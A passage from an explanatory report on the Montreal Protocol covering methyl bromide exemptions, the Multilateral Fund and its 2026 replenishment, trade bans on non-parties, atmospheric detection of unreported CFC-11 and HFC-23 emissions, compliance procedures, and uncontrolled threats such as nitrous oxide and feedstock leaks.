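Farmers injected methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Millers and food companies fumigated buildings and stored goods with it. Few of these uses could have passed the essential-use test, because most were not necessary for society to function. In 1997, the parties brought the developed countries' phase-out deadline forward to 2005 and adopted a looser test for "critical" uses.

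Under that test, the requesting government determines that losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption" and that users have no feasible alternative. The conditions on reducing use and drawing on stocks are similar to those for essential uses, but developed countries must also show that they are researching alternatives. TEAP's methyl bromide committee reviews each request, and the parties approve tonnages for a given year. The exemption is separate from the treaty's exclusion for quarantine treatments, which needs no yearly approval.

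The United States received more than half of the tonnage approved for 2005. Its baseline, the amount it consumed in 1991, was about 25,500 tonnes. The parties approved these amounts for its critical uses:

| Year | Tonnes approved | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,082 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,233 | 13% |
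| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,023 | 4% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2.2% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The 2005 figure includes about 600 tonnes that the parties added after the March 2004 decision at issue in *NRDC v. EPA*. By 2016 the exemption covered only Californian strawberry fields and dry-cured pork, and the United States requested no exemption for later years.

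Critics saw the early approvals as an abuse. In 2003 and 2004 the treaty had limited developed countries to 30% of their baselines. For 2005, the first year of the supposed ban, the parties let the United States use 37% of its baseline. The new production they approved in March 2004 was 30% of the baseline, the same as the old limit, so on paper the ban required no cut in new supply in 2005. American companies also held large stocks, which governments had to consider under the criteria. The government requesting an exemption judged for itself whether a market would suffer.

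The opposing view is that the exemption allowed some continued use without undermining the phase-out. The approved tonnage fell every year, and the parties usually approved less than the United States requested. The total over twelve years was about 42,000 tonnes, a large amount for a banned chemical. But under the 1995 timetable, which the 2005 deadline replaced, the United States could have used half its baseline each year from 2005 to 2009, a total of about 64,000 tonnes, before any exemptions. The 2005 deadline was therefore stricter, even with generous exemptions.

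The critics are probably right about the first few years, when stocks could have met more of the demand. The later record favours the safety-valve view, since the exemption would not have shrunk to 235 tonnes if growers had captured it. The yearly review seems to have mattered more than the definition of "critical", because growers had to argue their case again every year while alternatives improved. But the claim that the exemptions saved the phase-out is still a guess, because nobody can show that the United States would have defied the treaty without them.

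The leniency also did relatively little harm to the ozone layer, because methyl bromide is so short-lived. The extra emissions of 2005 had almost disappeared by the time the exemptions ended.

### A later start for developing countries

Exemptions help with particular uses, but in 1987 developing countries had a more general objection. Industrialised countries had released most of the CFCs in the air, and poorer countries were being asked to give up cheap refrigeration just as their citizens were beginning to afford it.

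A ten-year grace period helped developing countries (Article 5 parties) accept tighter limits. Under the final timetable, they had to freeze their consumption of the original CFCs in July 1999 at its 1995–1997 average, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and reach zero in 2010. By then, companies in developed countries had worked without CFCs for years, so a refrigerator maker in a developing country could buy equipment that others had already tested, often at a lower price.

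The delay also caused problems. Article 5 parties could increase their use in the meantime, and some did, so more factories had to be converted later. The delay left CFCs legal and cheap in some countries while others banned them. Smugglers exploited the price difference, and by the mid-1990s the United States had a large black market in CFCs for older car air conditioners.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

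Developing countries get money to replace production lines as well as later deadlines. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which must meet these countries' "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the limits. An incremental cost is one that a company would not have had without the treaty. Suppose a factory spends $1.2 million to stop using a controlled refrigerant, including $200,000 for extra capacity. The incremental cost is $1 million. If a company from a developed country owns 15% of the factory, the Fund deducts that share and pays $850,000.

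The word "agreed" protects donors, because applicants can't claim whatever costs they choose. An Executive Committee, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries, approves the projects and the rules on which costs count. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. Recipients therefore can't award themselves money without donors' support, and donors can't impose conditions alone, as they could if votes were weighted by contribution. The parties adopted a similar double majority for adjustments at the same meeting.

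The Multilateral Fund has made $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The World Bank and the UN's development, environment and industrial organisations carry out most of its work. The Fund pays for factory conversions, government ozone offices and training for technicians who repair cooling equipment.

Under Article 5 of the treaty, developing countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" the financial help and technology transfer that the treaty promises. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the Secretariat that it cannot comply because this help was inadequate. The next Meeting of the Parties then decides what to do, and until it does, the other parties cannot use the non-compliance procedure against that country.

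This clause gives developing countries some security when they accept an adjustment. If donors vote for a tighter limit and then refuse to pay, they weaken their case for enforcing it. But the clause doesn't automatically suspend a limit, and it doesn't set how much donors must contribute. The parties negotiate that amount every three years.

### The 2026 replenishment

In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new money and $335 million carried over from earlier budgets, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The total covers 41–57% of TEAP's estimate of $1.230–1.692 billion.

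IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) puts the average replenishment until then at about $500 million. The new total is above that average but well below the record budget of nearly $1 billion for 2024–2026.

Much of the gap comes from how TEAP counted. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), published in May, gave a slightly higher first estimate, which delegates debated in July. TEAP told the United States that, as its instructions required, it had measured cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual use. If a country with a baseline of 100 uses 80 and its limit falls to 90, TEAP's method counts a reduction of 10, even though the country already complies. TEAP also assumed that all 19 Article 5 parties then outside the Kigali Amendment would join, and conceded to Japan that this was optimistic.

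Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and New Zealand complained that overestimates left large sums to carry over. The United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist".

Indonesia, Türkiye, China and Lebanon replied that developing countries' needs were increasing and that the money should match TEAP's figures. Cuba pointed out that countries that use very little refrigerant have high fixed costs per tonne, since even a small island needs import licences, trained technicians and data collection. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and others wanted the estimate to include work that TEAP had left out, such as managing refrigerants when equipment is scrapped.

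The Secretariat says the agreed package ensures "continued and adequate support", but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought the package did not reflect real and growing needs.

The $335 million left over is the donors' best evidence, but it has two possible explanations. Countries may have needed less than expected, or the Fund may have been slow or too strict in approving projects. The *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, took the second view a year earlier and said that underspending meant "missed opportunities". By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is a small part of a budget of nearly $1 billion, but these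 plans cover only the earliest and loosest limits, so they are a poor guide to the cost of later cuts.

The donors' point about baselines is sound for a single year but weaker over a decade, because demand for cooling is growing quickly, and a country that uses 80 today may reach its limit of 90 unless it gets help to change course. TEAP also told delegates that some spending could move between three-year periods, so part of the shortfall may be spending postponed to a later period. That would make later budgets harder to agree, and TEAP already expects a need of $1.1–1.3 billion for 2030–2032, allAfrica reported. The work on HCFCs can be delayed only slightly if it is to meet the 2030 deadline.

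### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 adds to the financial incentive to join by restricting trade with non-parties. From 1990 parties could not import the original CFCs and halons from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export to them. The parties also banned imports from non-parties of listed products that contain these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but decided this was impractical because customs officers could not tell how a board had been cleaned.

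The ban exempts a non-party that the parties find to be complying fully with the limits. It therefore puts pressure on a state to control its chemicals even if the state can't or won't sign the treaty.

Article 4(9) extends the trade ban to the amendments by treating a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that ratified the original Protocol but not the Copenhagen Amendment could still buy CFCs from other parties during its grace period, but it could not buy methyl bromide from them once the relevant ban took effect. So although an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, those that refuse can lose access to trade in the chemicals it controls.

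The parties can also restrict trade with a member. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had done this to any member.

Trade restrictions are only as effective as the customs checks that enforce them. In November 2026 the parties again failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. EcoPortal reports that they even disagreed about whether the Secretariat should prepare detailed reports that included online marketplaces.

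### Barrett's argument

The economist Scott Barrett gives the best-known account of why Article 4 mattered in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because no world government can force a state to keep it. Each state must do better inside the treaty than outside, given what the others do. Environmental treaties usually fail this test. Every state benefits from a thicker ozone layer, even if it keeps making CFCs, so each would like the others to bear the cost.

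A simple example shows how a trade ban can change this. Imagine 101 identical countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays 5, and its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 101 − 5 = 96. But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 4 if it doesn't cut.

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each broken trading relationship costs both countries 0.1. Let n be the number of other countries that have joined. A country that joins pays a net 4 for its cuts and loses trade with the 100 − n outsiders. A country that stays out loses trade with the n members. Joining is better if

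4 + 0.1(100 − n) < 0.1n

which is true when n is greater than 70. With fewer members than that, a country does better outside. With more, it does better inside, and each new member makes staying out more costly for the rest. The last country to decide would pay 4 to join and 10 to stay out.

Reaching 70 is difficult. The Protocol could enter into force only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, had ratified it. A state that joined early therefore didn't have to give up trade with most of the market on its own.

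The threat of a trade ban also had to be believable, since a ban hurts the countries that impose it. Barrett argues that members had their own reason to carry it out. If they cut production but kept buying from outsiders, CFC factories could move to countries without limits and sell back to members, which would undo the cuts. Members rarely have to carry out a threat that works, so the absence of trade wars over CFCs is consistent with this theory.

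### Did the trade ban bring states in?

South Korea is the usual example given to support Barrett's argument. It had a growing chemical industry and depended on exports of cars and electronics. It joined in 1992, just before the ban on exports to non-parties took effect. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the treaty's limits anyway, which makes sense if it wanted to keep its trade.

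China and India fit the argument less well. The trade rules had been in the Protocol since 1987, but both countries refused to join without financial help. Their large home markets made them less vulnerable to a trade ban. In London in 1990, donors gave the Fund $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if other countries joined, an offer aimed mainly at China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

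This suggests that money was decisive, or at least necessary, for the largest developing countries. The timing prevents a firmer conclusion, because the threat of the export ban, due in January 1993, became serious just as the money arrived. Barrett also considers the payments important. The two measures probably reinforced each other. Without an offer to pay for compliance, a trade ban against poor countries would have looked like bullying, and other governments might have hesitated to enforce it.

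Universal membership by itself is weak evidence for Barrett's argument, because the Vienna Convention has the same 198 parties and no trade ban. But that convention requires no cuts, so we still need to explain why every state accepted strict limits on CFCs. For rich countries, explanations unrelated to trade include the harm ozone loss would do to their own people and the arrival of substitutes.

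The Kigali Amendment is a cleaner test of Barrett's theory. Its ban on trading HFCs with states that have not ratified it starts only in 2033, yet 176 parties had joined by November 2026. Most states evidently didn't need an immediate ban, although they knew one was coming and many also wanted money from the Fund. If most of the remaining 22 parties ratify in 2031 and 2032, that will support the theory. If they join steadily before then, or stay out after the ban begins, the trade rules probably matter less than the theory implies.

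### What a state would lose by leaving

A developing country that left would lose the Fund's support. Once the withdrawal took effect, it would also lose access to other parties' HCFCs, which many of its existing air conditioners need. A rich country would lose less, because it pays into the Fund instead of receiving from it, and a ban on buying CFCs matters little to a country that stopped using them in 1996. But it would also gain little by leaving, because its companies closed or converted their CFC factories long ago and don't want to reopen them.

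HFCs are the exception, since rich countries still use them in large quantities and face deep cuts in 2029. Until the trade ban begins in 2033, a state that left could still buy HFCs from the remaining parties. The trade rules therefore provide the least protection when rich countries' HFC limits tighten most.

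## How atmospheric measurement exposes emissions that reports miss

A state can stay in the treaty and evade its limits by reporting less than its factories make, or companies on its territory can make a banned chemical without its knowledge. Under Article 7, each party sends the Secretariat yearly figures for production, imports and exports, but the Secretariat has no inspectors to check them. Most of the chemicals the treaty controls eventually reach the air, however, where scientists can measure them whatever governments report, a check that an AI treaty might lack.

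Experts estimate emissions in two ways. A bottom-up estimate starts from how much of a gas people make and use. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) gives an example in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). Parties reported 710 tonnes of HFC-23 for making other chemicals in 2024. TEAP assumes that 3.6% of this gas escapes, which gives emissions of 26 tonnes. A top-down estimate starts from the amount of a gas in the air and works back to the emissions that must have put it there.

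A bottom-up estimate shows which industries emit a gas, but it leaves out unreported emissions. A top-down estimate covers every source, but it gives only a total unless scientists have more detailed measurements. If the top-down figure is much higher, either the reports are incomplete or experts have misunderstood how the gas escapes or breaks down.

### From concentrations to emissions

The simplest top-down method treats the whole atmosphere as one well-mixed box and rearranges the earlier equation for how a gas builds up. If ΔB is the yearly change in the stock B, and T is again the lifetime, yearly emissions are

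E = ΔB + B/T

In words, emissions equal the change in the stock plus the amount that the atmosphere removed.

Take round figures for CFC-11. Suppose the air holds 6 million tonnes and the lifetime is 60 years, so the atmosphere removes 100,000 tonnes a year. If the stock falls by 50,000 tonnes a year, emissions are

−50,000 + 100,000 = 50,000 tonnes.

Now suppose the stock falls by only 25,000 tonnes a year. Emissions must have risen to 75,000 tonnes, even though the amount in the air is still falling. Anyone who checked only whether CFC-11 was declining would miss this 50 percent increase in emissions.

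The method's weak point is that scientists know a gas's lifetime only roughly. For CFC-11, the likely range is 43 to 67 years. If the lifetime is 50 years instead of 60, the atmosphere removes 120,000 tonnes a year instead of 100,000, and both emissions estimates rise by 20,000 tonnes, to 70,000 and 95,000. The difference between them is still 25,000 tonnes, so the method is much better at detecting a change in emissions than at measuring their level.

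### CFC-11 declined too slowly

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the ban became worldwide in 2010. The remaining emissions should have come from old foam and equipment and declined as the gas in them leaked out.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found rising emissions that reports had missed. The NOAA-led team used air that staff collected in flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites, and automatic instruments at some of them. The atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

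To turn these figures into emissions, the team used a model with one box for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and a third for the stratosphere. They estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13%. The increase is smaller than in the round-number example because the stock had shrunk by then and the decline was slowest only towards the end of the period.

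The separate boxes provided a second test. Most emissions occur in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so the north always has slightly more CFC-11. After 2012 this difference grew by half, which is what new northern emissions would cause.

Another possible explanation was that the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, might have been exchanging less air with the layer below, so the gas was disappearing more slowly. Montzka and colleagues tested this with detailed climate models driven by the observed winds. When they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated concentration fell faster than the real one and the gap between the hemispheres didn't grow. Changes in the winds could account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

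Old foam was another possible source. In 2008 foam and equipment held an estimated 1.42 million tonnes of CFC-11. If nobody was making more, leaks would have reduced this to roughly 950,000 tonnes by 2016. To produce the measured emissions, the remaining foam and equipment would have had to leak about 7% of their CFC-11 a year, compared with less than 4% in 2008. Demolishing old buildings could speed up the leaks, but this should have happened first in the rich countries that used most CFC-11 in the 1970s, and measured emissions in the United States were falling.

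Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn, suggested that new emissions of CFC-11 were coming from eastern Asia. Since at least 2009, samples with more HCFC-22 had also contained more dichloromethane, because industry in eastern Asia emits large amounts of both. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

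This was good detective work, but it was slow. Emissions began rising around 2013, and the paper appeared in May 2018. Sampling errors alone make the emissions estimate for a single year uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, and winds add more noise, so the team needed several years of data to be confident of a 13,000-tonne increase. There had also been an earlier warning, because scientists had expected the decline to speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002 and it never did. But as long as the decline was steady, a mistaken estimate of leaks from foam was a reasonable explanation.

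### Tracing the source to eastern China

Remote stations are good for measuring global totals because the air that reaches them is well mixed. To find a source, scientists need stations close enough to receive its plume before it spreads out. These stations measure many times a day and record a spike whenever the wind brings air from an emitting region. Researchers then use a weather model to trace where the air had been and calculate which pattern of emissions best explains the spikes.

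Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had monitoring stations in the right place to detect emissions from eastern China. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used the stations' records to estimate that eastern China had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*, the increase came mainly from the provinces of Hebei and Shandong and accounted for 40–60% or more of the global rise.

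The University of Bristol (2019) acknowledged that air measurements could not identify the companies responsible, or even the industry. A campaign group had helped to fill this gap the year before, when its investigation in China found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by makers of insulating foam. The investigation showed officials which industry to inspect, but without the atmospheric evidence, a government could have dismissed its findings as the work of a few bad firms.

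The measurements did not establish where the rest of the global rise, which could be around half, came from. Rigby's team found no significant increase in other regions with suitable stations, but much of the world has none. The measurements also did not establish how much CFC-11 the factories had made. Production exceeded emissions in those years because foam releases only some of the gas during manufacture. The remainder is now in buildings and cooling equipment and will escape later.

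### The response and the fall in emissions

In November 2018 the parties asked their panels to investigate and governments to share what they knew. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal production. Chinese authorities also found and closed some illegal factories.

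NOAA (2021) reported that global emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, returning to their level before 2013. A companion study, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), put the region's emissions at 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes a year before the rise.

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty. Montzka thought the Protocol appeared to have passed "a major test". That is fair, because emissions fell within about a year of the first paper, and the extra CFC-11 was too little to delay the ozone layer's recovery much. The timing strongly suggests that exposing the emissions helped reduce them.

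But the success depended partly on luck. The illegal industry happened to be upwind of two good stations, and the Chinese government chose to act while it was still disputing the evidence. Eastern China explains only part of the fall. If its emissions were around 14,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, they dropped by about 9,000 tonnes, or half of the global decline. The emissions that nobody has located seem to have fallen at about the same time. They may have come from parts of China that the stations could not observe, or from producers elsewhere who cut back after reading the news, but nobody has shown which.

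### HFC-23, a by-product that factories must destroy

The second case, involving HFC-23, has lasted longer and has not ended as well. HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of fluoropolymers such as non-stick coatings. The treaty gives it a global warming potential of 14,800, the highest of any HFC on its list. Factories can burn it or collect it for sale. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy it as far as practicable.

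Parties reported that their factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released 1,003 tonnes, or about 4%. China reported 938 tonnes of these emissions across 23 factories, the United States 57 tonnes across ten, and the European Union 1.5 tonnes across four.

The atmospheric measurements give a very different figure. The scientific panel estimates that global HFC-23 emissions peaked at 17,000 ± 1,000 tonnes a year in 2018 and 2019, then fell to 14,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, where they stayed from 2022 to 2024. Using the treaty's global warming potential for HFC-23, 14,000 tonnes warm the climate as much as 207 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* compares this to the yearly emissions of 48 million cars.

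An error in the gas's lifetime can't explain the difference. HFC-23 stays in the air for more than 200 years, so the B/T term in the box model is only about 2,000 tonnes a year. Most of the emissions estimate comes from the measured growth in the atmospheric stock.

TEAP therefore searched for sources outside the main reports. Its estimates, in tonnes a year, use the latest data available for each source:

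| Source | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|
| By-product emissions that parties reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Making fluoropolymer ingredients from HCFC-22 | 100–1,000 |
| HFC-23 that leaves HCFC-22 factories in acid, waste water and products | 10–1,000 |
| Fire protection, very cold refrigeration and electronics | 280–300 |
| Other known sources | 133–223 |
| Total | about 1,500–3,500 |

Some of these sources are obscure. HCFC-22 factories also produce hydrochloric acid, and a little HFC-23 dissolves in it and escapes wherever the buyer uses the acid. TEAP calculates that this could release about 700 tonnes a year if factories did nothing to prevent it. Some newer refrigerants also break down in the air into compounds that can form HFC-23, but that adds less than about 200 tonnes.

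Even the highest total leaves a gap on the order of 10,000 tonnes that TEAP says it can't explain. The Scientific Assessment Panel found a similar gap in the figures for 2022 and 2023, so two more years of study have barely narrowed it. TEAP also found no new source or change in manufacturing since 2015 that could account for the higher emissions after 2014.

Factories may be releasing far more HFC-23 than they report. Subtracting TEAP's other sources from the measured total leaves 11,500 to 13,500 tonnes. If all of this came from the factories in the reports, they would be releasing about half of the HFC-23 they generate, instead of 4%. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), a study led by University of Bristol chemist Ben Adam, supports this explanation. It found that global emissions in 2023 were still five times those reported for 2021,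 and that emissions from eastern China were well above reported levels.

TEAP is more cautious. It doesn't know whether the reports cover every relevant factory, or whether all parties count leaks and vents the same way. Average emissions per factory vary widely between countries, and the panel could not fully explain why. A factory might honestly report what leaves its incinerator but overlook what escapes when the incinerator is shut down for repairs. The factory would still be failing to control the gas, but better instruments on its vents would do more to fix this than a search for hidden production.

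### What the parties have done about the gap

The parties have responded mainly by asking for more information. In 2024 they called for more atmospheric monitoring of HFC-23 and more research into its sources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes the discrepancy as one of the more contentious issues at the 2025 meeting. The parties at that meeting invited countries with HCFC-22 factories to explain how they estimate their emissions, and to report how much HFC-23 they generate, capture, destroy and store. The explanations were voluntary, and only China, the European Union, Peru and Russia provided further information.

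The parties adopted another mild decision in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it encourages them to share emissions estimates based on atmospheric observations, again voluntarily, and asks the scientific panel for further analysis. This could still help, because a government with a measuring station may have data that would show which region the missing emissions come from. But a government that wants to hide its emissions has little reason to share such data.

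The law probably explains the contrast with CFC-11. Any new production of CFC-11 for foam, in any country, was a breach. Making HFC-23 as a by-product is legal, and the duty to destroy it applies only as far as "practicable". A global total far above what countries report is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't prove that a particular state has broken the treaty.

### How the treaty answers a breach

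The 1987 text left the parties to decide later how to treat a member that broke its limits. They adopted a procedure in Copenhagen in 1992. An Implementation Committee of ten members, two from each of five regions, examines possible breaches and recommends a response, and the Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision.

A case can begin when the Secretariat notices a problem in a party's data, when another party submits a complaint with supporting information, or when a government reports itself. The committee then asks the country for an explanation, and usually for a plan with dates for returning to its limits.

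The parties' list of possible measures runs from assistance, such as technical advice or money, to formal cautions and finally the suspension of rights under the treaty. Russia shows how assistance can work. In 1995 it told the parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. Donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. North Korea's suspension in 2025 was the first, 33 years after the parties adopted the list.

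Assistance gives governments a reason to report honestly, which is especially important in a system that relies on self-reporting. If the first response to an admitted breach were a penalty, a struggling country would do better to falsify its figures. Most breaches probably come from weak administration or lack of money.

The procedure is much less suited to dealing with concealment. The committee works mainly from the figures that parties report, so a country that reports zero production appears to comply. In the CFC-11 case, the parties do not appear to have formally found China in breach. Pressure came from published science, campaigners and questions at meetings. Another government could have filed a complaint citing the measurements from Gosan, but governments have rarely if ever done so, presumably because they expect to need each other's cooperation on other matters.

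HFC-23 is harder still, because the parties would first have to agree on what is practicable and then on which factories had fallen short. A small case in Belgium suggests that identifying the source of emissions matters more than punishing the emitter. A chemical plant there released HFC-23 from a different process, and TEAP reports that it cut these emissions significantly once someone had identified the source.

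### Too few stations

After the CFC-11 case, Ray Weiss, who helped to lead one of the main measurement programmes, told the University of Bristol (2021) that the parties were already taking steps to expand the monitoring network's coverage in key regions. Scientists can use existing stations to estimate regional emissions in much of Europe, North America and eastern Asia, but the stations cover far less of Africa, South America, India, Russia and the Middle East.

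The gap matters because chemical production moves. A network that monitors the factories of the 1990s will miss new ones in places that had no such industry then. Methyl bromide, like HFC-23, has unaccounted-for emissions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the methyl bromide committee told delegates in July 2025 that recent papers had found emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year from unknown sources in 2011–2020. The gas also has natural sources, so that total is harder to interpret without regional data.

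The work since then has been preparatory. The parties discussed the gaps in 2022 and asked for an evaluation of potential sites in 2024. According to UNEP, this work also covered the cost of building stations by the 2025 meeting. In July 2026 the working group considered possible pilot sites.

In November 2026 the parties discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, and took no decision. They agreed the subject was important, but could not agree on matters such as the operating arrangements for countries that might host a station. The talks also covered who would govern the stations, who would pay, who could use the data, and who would be liable.

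A station needs trained staff and careful calibration for decades, and a poor country has reason to ask who will pay after the first grant runs out. A station also collects evidence about its host as well as its neighbours, so a government that is unsure what its own factories emit may prefer strict rules on who sees the data. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma suggest a partial solution, because a station in a willing country can detect emissions from a neighbour upwind. This works less well for large countries whose factories are far from any border.

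A new station needs several years of data before it can show a change in emissions, and it can't show what emissions were before it opened, so later spending can't make up for a delay in building it. Rigby and colleagues were able to show that emissions from eastern China had risen because the two stations they used already had records from before 2013.

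## What the treaty has been slow to control or has left out

The parties have at least agreed that factories should destroy HFC-23, but they have set no limit on several threats to the ozone layer, sometimes long after the evidence arrived. The treaty does not simply follow the evidence, since the largest of these omissions, nitrous oxide, is a serious problem that scientists have long known about.

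### Nitrous oxide

In 1970 the chemist Paul Crutzen described how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. Nitrous oxide (N₂O) stays in the air for more than a century, and in the stratosphere some of it turns into nitric oxide (NO), which runs through a cycle much like chlorine's:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Nitrous oxide has an ozone-depleting potential of only about 0.017, so it takes nearly 60 tonnes of it to destroy as much ozone as one tonne of CFC-11. But people release about 10 million tonnes a year, equivalent to about 170,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Roughly three quarters of it comes from farming. In 2009 A. R. Ravishankara, John Daniel and Robert Portmann reported in *Science* that nitrous oxide had become the most damaging ozone-depleting emission and would probably remain so throughout the century. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment estimated that human emissions of nitrous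 oxide in 2020 did more than twice as much harm as emissions of all CFCs. Nitrous oxide now ranks first partly because the treaty cut CFC emissions, which did several times as much damage at their 1987 peak.

In 2013 the researcher David Kanter and colleagues proposed using the Protocol to manage nitrous oxide. When Lesotho briefly sought an assessment in July 2026, opponents objected to the extra work, and one warned that limits could raise fertiliser costs and threaten food security, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Switzerland, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa welcomed further discussion, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

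Some of the objections were weak. Russia said nitrous oxide had no connection with atmospheric ozone, which contradicts half a century of chemistry. It also pointed to a European air pollution agreement on nitrogen oxides, but that agreement covers nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide, not nitrous oxide. The ozone treaties already mention nitrous oxide, in an annex to the Vienna Convention.

A stronger objection is that controlling nitrous oxide would be impractical. Soil microbes make most of the gas from fertiliser and manure, so governments have no product whose manufacture they could cap. Farmers can reduce emissions by applying fertiliser more carefully, but officials would have to check millions of fields. A small share comes from factories that make nitric acid and adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, and these factories can destroy most of the gas with existing equipment. Switzerland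 raised the issue of industrial uses in July, and the parties could study those without deciding anything about farms.

### Feedstocks

The treaty's definition of production leaves out feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. This exclusion looked harmless in the 1990s, when TEAP estimated that only about 0.5% of feedstocks leaked and expected their use to decline.

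*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Reported feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% of what factories produce now typically escapes: 2.5% during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% during conversion into the final product. For carbon tetrachloride, the total is 4.3%.

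The two errors multiply. An industry that used 100 tonnes of feedstock in 2000 and leaked 0.5% would have emitted half a tonne. At 263 tonnes and 3.6%, it would emit 9.5 tonnes, 19 times as much. Tonnage is only a rough guide to harm, though. HCFC-22 makes up about half of feedstock use and carbon tetrachloride 18%, but carbon tetrachloride's ODP is twenty times as high, so it accounts for about seven times as much potential ozone loss.

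A co-chair of TEAP's medical and chemicals committee told delegates in July 2026 that the old estimate had been the panel's best and was based mainly on plants in the United States and the European Union. But the exclusion has no review date, so the parties did not have to revisit it when the industry grew and changed.

The treaty has increased demand for some feedstocks. Factories use carbon tetrachloride to make hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which are replacing HFCs. Other feedstocks go into plastics for car batteries and non-stick coatings, so demand for feedstocks would have grown even without the treaty.

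Reimann and colleagues projected when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere would fall to their 1980 level:

| Leakage from feedstocks | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Current rates | 2073 (range 2072–2077) |
| 0.5% | 2066 |
| None | 2065 |

Ozone should recover earlier than these dates, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy it. The differences between the rows matter more than the dates. Cutting leaks to 0.5% would gain seven years, and eliminating them would gain only one more. Governments could therefore get most of this gain without banning feedstocks if factories leaked as little as TEAP once thought they did. A ban would also stop production of HFOs and many plastics.

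The delay would be well over ten years, rather than seven, if feedstock use kept growing at its recent rate until 2050. It could also be shorter than seven years, since the projection assumes that factories will still leak at today's rates in 2100.

Researchers studying carbon tetrachloride had proposed higher leakage rates by 2016. The 2022 assessment found that factories were releasing more feedstock chemicals than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The parties adopted a decision on minimising feedstock emissions in 2024, but a follow-up failed in November 2025.

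Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the sponsors of that follow-up only wanted countries to provide information voluntarily. Opponents complained of the burden, pointed out that the treaty exempts feedstocks, and questioned whether feedstocks were causing the extra emissions. Delegates deleted an invitation to submit emissions data. They then failed to agree on whether TEAP should model the effect on the ozone layer, and on whether to ask about halon-1301, which factories use to make the insecticide fipronil. TEAP had calculated an exceptionally high leakage rate for that use.

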